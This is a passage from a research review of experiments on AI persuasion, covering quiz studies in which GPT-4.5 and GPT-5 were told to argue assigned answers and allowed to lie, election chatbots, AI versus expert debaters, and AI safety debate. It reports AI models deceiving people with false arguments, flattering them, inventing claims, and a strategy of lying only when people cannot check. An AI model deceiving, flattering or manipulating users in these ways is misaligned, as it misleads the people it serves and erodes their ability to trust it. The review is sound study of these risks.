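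This is encouraging for the defense, since it suggests that a manipulator's chatbot loses influence as people use it. But the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers did not commit to it in advance, and the decline was gradual. On the tenth question, Claude was still about as persuasive as a human.

### Four experiments with an AI adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the truth advantage more directly. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic, probability and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were deliberately tricky, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is speeding up (forward). People in a preliminary test answered only 47 percent of them correctly.

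Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations it built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, which was the main test, the AI always argued against the participant's own answer.

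Everyone in the final conversation started with the answer the AI opposed, so the AI had to change their mind whether its argument was true or false. This removes much of the difficulty with the earlier quiz. The researchers counted a success when the participant switched to the AI's answer.

They also preregistered their main tests, publicly recording them before analyzing the data. Other comparisons were exploratory and are more likely to be flukes, because researchers who examine many patterns will find some by chance. The table shows how often true and false arguments succeeded with people who disagreed.

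| Experiment and conversations | True answer | False answer | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, final conversation | 76% | 82% | Preregistered, not significant |
| 1 and 2: AI, first conversation | 84% | 57% | Exploratory, significant |
| 3: AI, first four conversations, right answers never shown | 81% | 48% | Exploratory, significant |
| 3: one-line hint instead of a conversation, right answers never shown | 25% | 32% | Exploratory, no truth advantage |
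| 4: AI, final conversation | 78% | 63% | Preregistered, just short of significance |
| 4: human, final conversation | 65% | 33% | Preregistered, significant |

Experiment 1 included 123 students and found no truth advantage in its main test. But the researchers had chosen final questions on which each person was least sure, with an average confidence of only 21 percent, while the earlier conversations were about questions on which people felt very sure. In the first conversation, before the AI had any track record, true arguments did better than false ones. The difference was significant in Experiment 2, which had 128 students, and in the two experiments combined.

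Experiment 3, with 420 students, made the AI's task harder. The final question was the one each student was most confidently right about, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer. It still succeeded in 42 percent of conversations, compared with 17 percent for a hint that only named an answer.

The largest gap for the AI in the table, 81 to 48 percent, also comes from Experiment 3, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In those conversations, one group's AI always argued for the truth and the other's never did, so any effect of the AI's past honesty is mixed with the effect of what it was currently arguing. In the first conversations, before the AI had a record, the figures were 65 and 59 percent, which is not a significant difference.

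Experiment 4 is the best test of the truth advantage. It used confident answers throughout, assigned true and false positions at random in the final conversation, and recruited adults online. Some participants talked with GPT-5, a newer model, and others with another participant whom the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer. When the results for human and AI persuaders were combined, persuaders did significantly better arguing for the truth, but the humans accounted for most of this advantage. GPT-5's gap of 15 points between true and false positions had a *p*-value of 0.06, which means that a gap at least that large would appear about 6 percent of the time if no truth advantage existed.

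### When the truth has an advantage

To see why the results varied, Jones and colleagues combined 677 AI conversations from all four experiments in which the AI's track record did not determine whether it was arguing for the truth. True arguments succeeded 81 percent of the time and false ones 71 percent. The gap depended heavily on how sure people had been beforehand. Their statistical model gives these estimates:

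| Confidence before the conversation | AI argues for the truth | AI argues for a falsehood | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | about 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | about 17 points |

Confidence protected people who were right much more than people who were wrong. Someone sure of a right answer can often explain why it is right and spot the error in an argument against it. Someone sure of a wrong answer has fewer good reasons to set against a good explanation. If this also holds outside a quiz, it helps people trying to correct false beliefs, because well-informed people are harder to mislead and misinformed people remain open to correction.

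It doesn't help people who are unsure, which could also explain why promotion and debunking had nearly equal effects on conspiracy beliefs, since those experiments admitted only undecided people. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. In the four experiments, people were at least 90 percent confident in only 21 percent of their first answers, and 45 percent of those confident answers were wrong. Only about 12 percent of first answers were therefore both right and firmly held, although the share would be larger for less tricky questions.

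The finding about the role of confidence is exploratory. Experiment 4 confirmed that a truth advantage exists among confident people, but it included no unsure people for comparison. The experiments that tested unsure people used a different model and mostly different participants.

Jones and colleagues infer that people also need to be able to argue back. With one-line hints, truth had no advantage even when people were confident. A conversation lets a person question a weak point until the persuader has to contradict itself or invent something implausible. But the hints gave no reasons, so truth may have lacked an advantage because people saw no reasons, rather than because they couldn't reply. The experiments did not include a written explanation that people could read but not answer, which would separate the two possibilities.

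Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) come closer to that comparison in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They showed 1,192 people statements from news headlines or trivia, followed by the AI's verdict on whether each was true. Some people also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, though less so when the stated reason did not logically support the verdict. This fits the idea that true claims have little advantage when people cannot reply. But GPT-3 is an old model, and honest explanations may more often tell people what they already think, which leaves less room for their beliefs to change.

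### Whether better persuaders need the truth less

Human persuaders had a truth advantage of 32 points in Experiment 4, about twice the AI's. Jones and colleagues suggest that only a weak persuader needs the facts on their side, because a strong one can make a good case for anything. They cite earlier research on debates before a judge, in which more skilled persuaders had a smaller truth advantage when they argued without an opponent. If so, the truth advantage may shrink as AI improves. The experiment does not establish this, because the difference between the human and AI truth advantages was not statistically significant.

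People may also be bad at lying, since the least successful persuaders were those defending a falsehood they did not believe. The researchers assigned positions without regard to what the human persuaders believed, so some had to argue against their own answers. Those who did succeeded 74 percent of the time when their assigned position was true and 26 percent when it was false. Persuaders who argued for their own answers succeeded 56 percent of the time when the position was true and 43 percent when it was false.

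AI models also had trouble defending some falsehoods. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded in 8 percent of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 where they defended the truth. Nearly half of the concessions came from one puzzle about sourdough that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The AI had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. After conceding, the AI almost never persuaded anyone.

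All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 conceded in 4.6 percent of its false arguments about the same questions. Concessions were too rare to explain the whole truth advantage, but any part of it that depends on the model failing to maintain a false argument could disappear with better models.

The AI's advantage may come from arguing for the answer it would normally give, which on these questions was also the true one, rather than from that answer being true. If a developer trained a model to favor a false claim, the model might then argue better for that claim than for the truth. Human persuaders provide some evidence against this explanation, since they argued for true answers about equally well whether they had first got the question right or wrong.

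### Flattery and resistance

In conversations where the AI disagreed with the participant, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Jones and colleagues had another model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, after checking a sample of labels against human judgments. An AI that complimented the person's intelligence or reasoning in its first message had 2.5 times the odds of success, which would raise a 70 percent chance to about 85 percent.

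The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An AI might compliment people who already sound receptive. The analysis of first messages accounts for how each person opened the conversation, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. When the researchers looked at each tactic separately, acknowledging the other person's point was correlated with failure, probably because an AI does this more when someone is resisting.

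Correctors and manipulators can both flatter, so this finding does not favor either. GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

People who said they enjoyed hard thinking were somewhat more difficult to persuade. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade.

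### Learning to distrust an adviser

The experiments also tested whether people stop trusting an AI that keeps misleading them. Some participants saw the right answer after every conversation, and others did not. The table shows how often the AI succeeded in the final conversation, after four in which it had always been right or always wrong.

| Participants in the final conversation | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
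|---|---|---|
| Unsure, shown the right answers (Experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not shown them (Experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, shown the right answers (Experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, not shown them (Experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the right answers trusted the always-wrong AI much less. Among people who didn't see them, it was as persuasive as an AI that had always been right, and the apparent difference in the last row is not significant. These comparisons were preregistered, and Experiment 3, in which people were randomly assigned to see the answers or not, confirmed the results.

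Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In Experiment 1, most people still followed the AI on a question they were unsure about, even though they had just seen it proved wrong four times in a row.

People who did not see the answers still noticed some of the AI's errors. In Experiment 2, they estimated that the always-right AI had made fewer mistakes, but they did not follow it more often. They seem to have been able to reject a particular false argument without concluding that the AI was unreliable.

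This appears to conflict with the fading that Schoenegger and colleagues found, since their quiz takers did not see the answers either. Sample size may explain most of the difference. A decline of 1.6 points per question adds up to about six points over five conversations, which is too little to detect with groups of around 40 people. Schoenegger and colleagues also paid people extra for correct answers, while Jones and colleagues did not.

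Showing people the answers can also help a patient manipulator. In Experiment 1, an AI that had been right four times then succeeded with a false claim 96 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for one that had been right half the time. The groups had only 24 and 21 people, but it is an obvious strategy to tell the truth whenever people can check and lie only when it matters.

Participants were also poor at recognizing bad intent. After seeing that the AI was always wrong, they thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them. A manipulator may therefore be able to pass off falsehoods as errors even after people discover them.

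### Politics, history and other subjects without an answer key

Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn quickly and clearly that a chatbot was wrong. Someone who cooks from a bad recipe finds out that evening, but the effects of bad career advice may take years to appear, and even then they could have other causes. In politics, voters never see what would have happened under the policy they rejected. Historians may settle a question about the past, but a person who asked a chatbot about it may not hear the answer.

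On such subjects, listeners seldom discover a lie, so a manipulator's chatbot could keep misleading the same people with little loss of influence, and a corrector would gain little from having been right. This weakens one of the restraints on lying in Vaccari's model, the risk to the liar's reputation.

The quiz results may not fully carry over to politics, because people are often attached to their political views. A committed voter may resist arguments from either side far more than a student resists an argument about a balloon. Strong political confidence could also protect false beliefs better than confidence did in the quizzes, since believers may have already heard the usual objections and learned answers to them.

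Journalists and fact-checkers can tell people when a chatbot is wrong, but the experiments tested only corrections from the study itself, which participants had little reason to doubt. A voter may dismiss a fact-checker as partisan. Testing chatbots on questions with clear answers, and publishing the results, might avoid some of that suspicion. In the experiments, people who saw an AI fail on four questions trusted it less on a different question, so a chatbot's poor record on checkable facts could make people more cautious about its political claims, though neither study tested this.

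## Whether accurate claims persuade more than false ones

In the quizzes, researchers decided whether the AI defended a true or a false answer, but they didn't control the claims it made. A chatbot can support a true answer with an invented study, or a false one with real statistics. Testing whether accuracy itself persuades people therefore requires checking the individual claims in the transcripts, which three large studies have done. Their conversations were mostly about politics, so they are more useful for learning whether accurate evidence persuades people than whether defending a correct answer does.

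### How researchers count and check claims

The studies use variants of the automated fact-checking in Costello and colleagues' experiments, in which one model picks out the claims and another scores their accuracy. The researchers then compare the number and accuracy of the claims with how far people's opinions moved.

Researchers use AI to check claims because there are too many for people to check. In their 2025 experiments with about 77,000 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. They also gave 198 messages to two professional fact-checkers, whose results correlated with the AI's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. That is good enough for comparing large groups of conversations. But the checking model was a version of GPT-4o, which was also one of the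 models being tested for persuasion, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

The results are correlational because the researchers randomly assigned models and instructions, not claims. An instruction to use more facts may also make a chatbot write longer messages or sound more confident. Comparing individual conversations is even more likely to mislead, because an interested participant asks more questions and so sees more claims, and may have been easier to persuade anyway. None of the three studies isolated the effect of accuracy, which would require giving some people true claims and others equally plausible false ones, in equal numbers and on the same topic.

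### Changes that raised persuasion and lowered accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5, a difference of about three points. Some of this advantage may come from length, since a seven-turn conversation can hold far more evidence than 200 words.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective was to present a lot of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing were both less effective than the plain instruction. Tailoring arguments to personal information added less than half a point. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated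 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. But accuracy fell when the most persuasive models were told to use facts. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under that instruction, and 62 percent of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate.

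Training had similar effects. The table shows how several changes affected persuasion and the share of claims that were accurate.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025) in place of an older one (August 2024) | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models send whichever of at least 12 draft replies another model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
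| Open models learn to imitate about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B, already told to use facts, is told to fabricate them | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The first two rows show the tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy. The third shows that the tradeoff is avoidable, because training on successful conversations made models more accurate without making them less persuasive.

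Choosing among draft replies also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. Many such models can run on a laptop, outside any company's safeguards, and this mainly helps manipulators.

The tradeoff between persuasion and accuracy lowers the share of claims that are true, but not their number. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers predicted would persuade most moved opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. They made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. True claims therefore rose from about five per conversation to between 15 and 16, and false claims from about one to between six and seven. Because both increased, we can't tell from these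 totals which changed people's opinions.

### Election chatbots with the same instructions and unequal accuracy

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for opposing candidates in three national elections, and for and against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The two sides had the same instructions apart from the names and goals, and in the presidential race both chatbots were told to be respectful and "fact-based". The table shows how far apart people ended up after talking to opposing chatbots.

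| Contest | Gap in preference between people who heard opposing chatbots | Gap when chatbots avoided specific facts | Gap in accuracy between the chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 (2,306 people) | 2.9 points | — | 22.5 points, lower for Trump |
| Canada, 2025 (1,530 people) | 10.0 points | 4.2 points | 4.7 points, lower for Poilievre |
| Poland, 2025 (2,118 people) | 9.9 points | 2.2 points | 6.3 points, lower for Nawrocki |
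| Massachusetts ballot measure (193 people without extreme views) | 22.7 points | — | No significant difference |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides, so each chatbot's own effect was smaller. If the two Canadian chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people about five points. In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, and the one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Cornell University). The 3.9-point effect was about four times that of conventional advertisements tested in the previous two presidential elections.

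Instructing chatbots to avoid facts removed more than half of the gap in Canada and more than three quarters of it in Poland. Because Lin and colleagues randomly assigned this instruction, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation that facts help a chatbot persuade. But the instruction also led chatbots to ask fewer thought-provoking questions and answer fewer objections in advance. Like *Just the Facts*, the experiment doesn't show whether the facts had to be true.

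In all three national elections, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate were less accurate. The American gap was by far the largest, and it was not limited to one model. When 12 other models each wrote an opening reply to 400 of the participants, pro-Trump replies scored 48.7 points lower for accuracy on average. The gap shrank as the real conversations went on. The published regression implies that it fell from about 35 points in the first message to about nine in the fourth, mostly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate.

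In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know". If a model has fewer accurate facts for one side, it may exaggerate the ones it has. Waldron reports that Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, noted that social media users on the right also share more inaccurate information than those on the left.

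Some of the gap may come from the scoring. The checker rated whole passages and marked some down for being one-sided as well as for being false. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Trump's integrity and to one praising Harris's transparency, which it labelled subjective and biased. In Canada, the accuracy gap between the candidates' chatbots was about seven points when the chatbots avoided specific facts and about two when they used them. Vague praise may therefore account for more of that gap than false statistics.

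To check the scores for political bias, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of them, with explanations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with all 80, but participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. On 207 news articles, a related model's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, higher than the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers. The scoring is probably sound enough to establish the large American gap, but the smaller Canadian and Polish gaps are less certain.

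The pro-Trump chatbot was both less accurate and less persuasive than its rival. Inaccuracy might have made it less persuasive, but the two chatbots also argued for different politicians to different voters, most of whom already had firm opinions. The Massachusetts result is easier to interpret. Both sides' claims were mostly accurate, with a median score of 90, and the persuasive effects were the largest in the study. So a chatbot can have a large effect without being inaccurate, at least on a question that people have thought about less than a presidential race.

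### AI against debaters and canvassers

People who argue for a living might make up for using fewer facts by choosing them better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Their paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is the revised version of *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued by text for positions on British policy, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions compared with an unrelated chat.

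| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Members of the public chosen at random | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

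Forty-three debaters then returned for coaching. They practiced against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them in that experiment.

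The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The experiment changed speed and length together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

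The AI was also better than canvassers at raising money. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with the AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, participants gave 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking with the AI.

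These results apply to strangers exchanging text messages. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may respond differently to someone they already trust, such as their own doctor. They also disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers as a real campaign worker might. The main implication for the balance between correctors and manipulators is that both can now replace skilled people with something more persuasive and much cheaper. A group that could never have hired a champion debater gains more than one that already employs good communicators.

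### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, the researchers asked participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

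About 14 percent of the AI's effect on opinions therefore remained at the follow-up. If a persuader reached a tenth of a population once, average opinion at the follow-up would be only about 0.2 points from where it started. A side that can talk to the same people every month has a large advantage over one that talks to them once, if repeated conversations keep working, which this study did not test.

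Follow-ups that came sooner, such as the one-month follow-up in the 2025 British experiments, found more of the effect remaining because less time had passed. Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month in the American election experiment, but they calculated that figure by comparing each person's immediate change with the same person's change at the follow-up. When they compared the groups that had heard opposing chatbots, about 26 percent of the difference in candidate preference remained, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

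The corrections of conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 experiments held up better, at least for two months. Changes in political opinion may fade faster because people keep hearing both sides, or because there is no settled answer to remember. If so, correctors would have an advantage on factual questions because their effects would last longer. But no one has followed corrected beliefs for ten months, and none of these studies compared how long true and false claims kept their effect.

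### Whether listeners respond to accuracy

In the first two experiments of the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims in a group accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89), while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75). If listeners gave weight only to true claims, counting only those should have predicted the persuasive effect better.

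This comparison is suggestive, but it rests on only 13 groups. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.36 to 0.92. The count of accurate claims also has more measurement error, because the fact-checking model has to judge the claims as well as count them. This error alone would lower the R² for accurate claims, even if accuracy mattered to listeners.

In the same study, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with people's sense of having learned a lot. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims from the conversation alone. Their ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of inaccurate claims.

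This is a problem for Mercier's argument that people are hard to fool. These participants could judge whether a claim was relevant and supported the conclusion, but few could know whether a figure about British housing or taxation was right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Adina Roskies made a similar point about the two 2025 studies. Roskies found it encouraging that evidence persuades people better than emotion does, but added that apparent facts sway them "regardless of their accuracy".

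The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion either. The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation. The coached debaters had raised their count by 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies that they made between four and five. The two were equally persuasive, so the debaters persuaded more per claim on average. At full speed the AI made about 37 claims, roughly eight times as many as the coached debaters, but was only 4.1 points more persuasive.

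These diminishing returns also help explain why the shorter replies in *Just the Facts* were as persuasive as the standard ones. The eight or so claims the shorter replies left out would probably have added too little persuasion for that experiment to detect.

### Unlimited invention or a larger stock of evidence

These findings seem to support the theoretical worry that persuaders willing to invent claims have the advantage, but they could also favor the truth, because a side with plenty of real evidence can make many claims without inventing any. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, a senior researcher on both 2025 studies, denied that lies are more compelling than the truth. On this account, persuaders resort to false claims when they run out of true ones, and the false claims persuade because they add to the number of claims made.

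Listeners rarely noticed false claims, and false claims had the same association with persuasion as true ones, which suggests that making up claims helps manipulators. A persuader who runs out of evidence can therefore keep making claims without any visible penalty, at least within one conversation. The pro-Trump chatbots fit this pattern, since they became less accurate when they might instead have made fewer claims.

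Other findings suggest that making up claims adds little persuasive power when true material is plentiful. Across the 2025 British experiments, inaccurate claims did not predict greater persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling Llama to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

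Costello and colleagues tested the question more directly by instructing a model to be accurate. The instruction made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but hardly affected its ability to debunk them. On most British policy issues, both sides can cite real statistics, so allowing a model to invent evidence may add little to its persuasiveness. Promoters of a conspiracy theory often have far fewer real facts to cite, although they can still mislead people with true statements.

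Both explanations can therefore be right, on different topics. A conversation has room for only so many claims, about 37 for an unrestricted AI in the 2026 study. A corrector with more than 37 relevant true claims can fill the whole conversation with them, and a manipulator can't fit in more by inventing claims. This is probably the case for vaccine safety, after decades of research. With a new rumor about a local clinic, the corrector may have only four or five facts, while the manipulator can still make 37 claims. If those facts persuaded people as much as the coached debaters' claims did, the manipulator would have an advantage of about four points. That estimate is rough because it takes a difference between people and AI on political issues and applies it to true and false claims.

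## Experiments in which both sides are heard

The studies described so far gave each participant one kind of persuasion, except that a corrective conversation followed promotion in Costello and colleagues' experiments. In the contest between AI and champion debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues matched each listener with either a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and nobody argued the other side. Long before chatbots could argue, political scientists showed the same people short written messages from both sides. More recently, AI safety researchers have used staged debates to expose people to both sides.

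### Competing political messages

A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration over others. Many early experiments gave people a single frame and found that their opinions shifted easily. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004) that citizens in a democracy usually hear more than one side. One of their questions was whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some people heard a frame that stressed free speech, some heard one that stressed the risk of violence, and others heard both. Each frame alone shifted answers in its own direction, but people who heard both mostly answered according to the values they already held.

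That is reassuring on a question about values, but on a factual question people may be falling back on a false belief.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman then varied the strength of the arguments. For *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), they asked a separate group to rate how effective arguments about limiting urban growth were, and then set strong and weak ones against each other. Two strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often, and a weak argument sometimes pushed people toward the other side. But Chong and Druckman measured strength by how persuasive people found an argument, so a persuasive falsehood could count as strong.

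In these experiments people read the opposing arguments together. Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) separated the arguments by days or weeks, and the most recent one usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had worn off. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) list several other experiments and observational studies with similar results.

If fading is the whole explanation, the advantage of speaking last should be temporary. Suppose a manipulator moves a listener 12 points away from the truth in January, and a corrector moves the listener 12 points toward it in February. Suppose also that 40 percent of a shift remains after one month and 14 percent after seven or eight, roughly in line with the follow-ups on British policy issues. Just after the second conversation, the manipulator's shift has shrunk to 4.8 points, so the listener is 7.2 points closer to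 the truth than at the start. By September, each shift is down to about 1.7 points and the corrector's lead has almost gone. Speaking last therefore matters most when people will soon act on their beliefs, as in the week before an election or a vaccination appointment.

Some people keep the opinion they formed first. In the 2010 experiments, those who judged each message as they read it gave more weight to the earlier one. Chong and Druckman found in *Counter-Framing Effects* that the best way to reply to an opponent depends on the audience, because people motivated to form strong opinions from an early message tend to defend them against later ones. If a correction comes only after a false claim has spread, the people who care most about the subject may already be hard to persuade.

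The last speaker's advantage also depends on an artificial setup in which people read whatever the researchers give them. In an experiment on health care policy, Druckman and colleagues let some participants choose what to read between sessions. These participants stuck with the first frame they had seen and rejected later ones, apparently because they looked for more material that agreed with it. Chatbot users can also choose what they read, so someone persuaded by a manipulator's chatbot can return to it and may never hear from the corrector.

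### AI debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who cannot work out the answer alone decides which of them is right. Their premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. This is nearly the opposite of Brandolini's law, that refuting a false claim takes much more effort than making one. Both could be true if refutations take a lot of effort to produce but are convincing once made.

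Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that is correct about half the time. The judge can ask questions, but no opponent replies. Consultancy resembles the one-sided conversations in most persuasion experiments, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an opponent.

The first clear success used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue over questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent when they had only the question.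 For judges that were weaker AI models, debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent. Debate also did better than consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

The truth had an unusual advantage in these debates because the debaters could quote the hidden story and the software marked which quotations were genuine. This is close to Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which an advocate can prove a fact but cannot fake one. Later experiments have given weaker results when judges and debaters have the same information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review this work in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and describe it as mixed. Without hidden information, debate does not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and one 2026 study found that it helps only when the debaters are better than the judge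 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Claims about COVID-19

People often already have opinions about a public controversy, unlike a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block airborne particles less well than surgical ones. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancies, one copy argued for an assigned answer. All the models had reference sources to cite, and each session took about 11 minutes.

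After debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. After consultancies, it slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The consultancy average hides two large and opposite effects, which appear when the sessions are regrouped by whether the consultant was right:

| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an AI arguing for the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 points |
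| Only an AI arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% | −23.5 points |
| Both | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +6.9 points |

This is about as close as any published experiment comes to testing whether honest and misleading AI arguments cancel out. Alone, the honest and the misleading AI had effects of nearly the same size. Hearing both raised accuracy by 6.9 points, whereas adding the two separate effects would predict a drop of 1.5 points. So when people heard both sides, the arguments for the right answer kept more of their effect than those for the wrong one.

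The opposing AI helped mainly by stopping the misleading AI from persuading judges to abandon right answers. Judges with mainstream views corrected a wrong answer in about 15 percent of sessions in both debate and consultancy. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 percent of consultancies and only 8.6 percent of debates.

Skeptical judges' accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 percent after debates and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent after consultancies. The difference between the formats was not statistically significant for this group. Their starting accuracy was almost the same as the mainstream group's, so their skeptical outlook had not led to many more errors on these claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a debate can correct a false belief that someone is attached to.

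Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after hearing one adviser they did worse than someone who always gave 50 percent, which would score 0.25. They were still overconfident after debates, especially when their confidence was above 80 percent.

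The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, a small sample. The debaters had sources that supported one side better than the other, whereas someone countering a manipulator's new rumor would have no such sources. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges. On the COVID-19 claims, models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time after debates, more often than the human judges.

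### A larger experiment on unfamiliar science

In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. For each topic they wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend them in three turns of at most 100 words. Each of the 507 participants judged a single topic, so practice could not affect the results.

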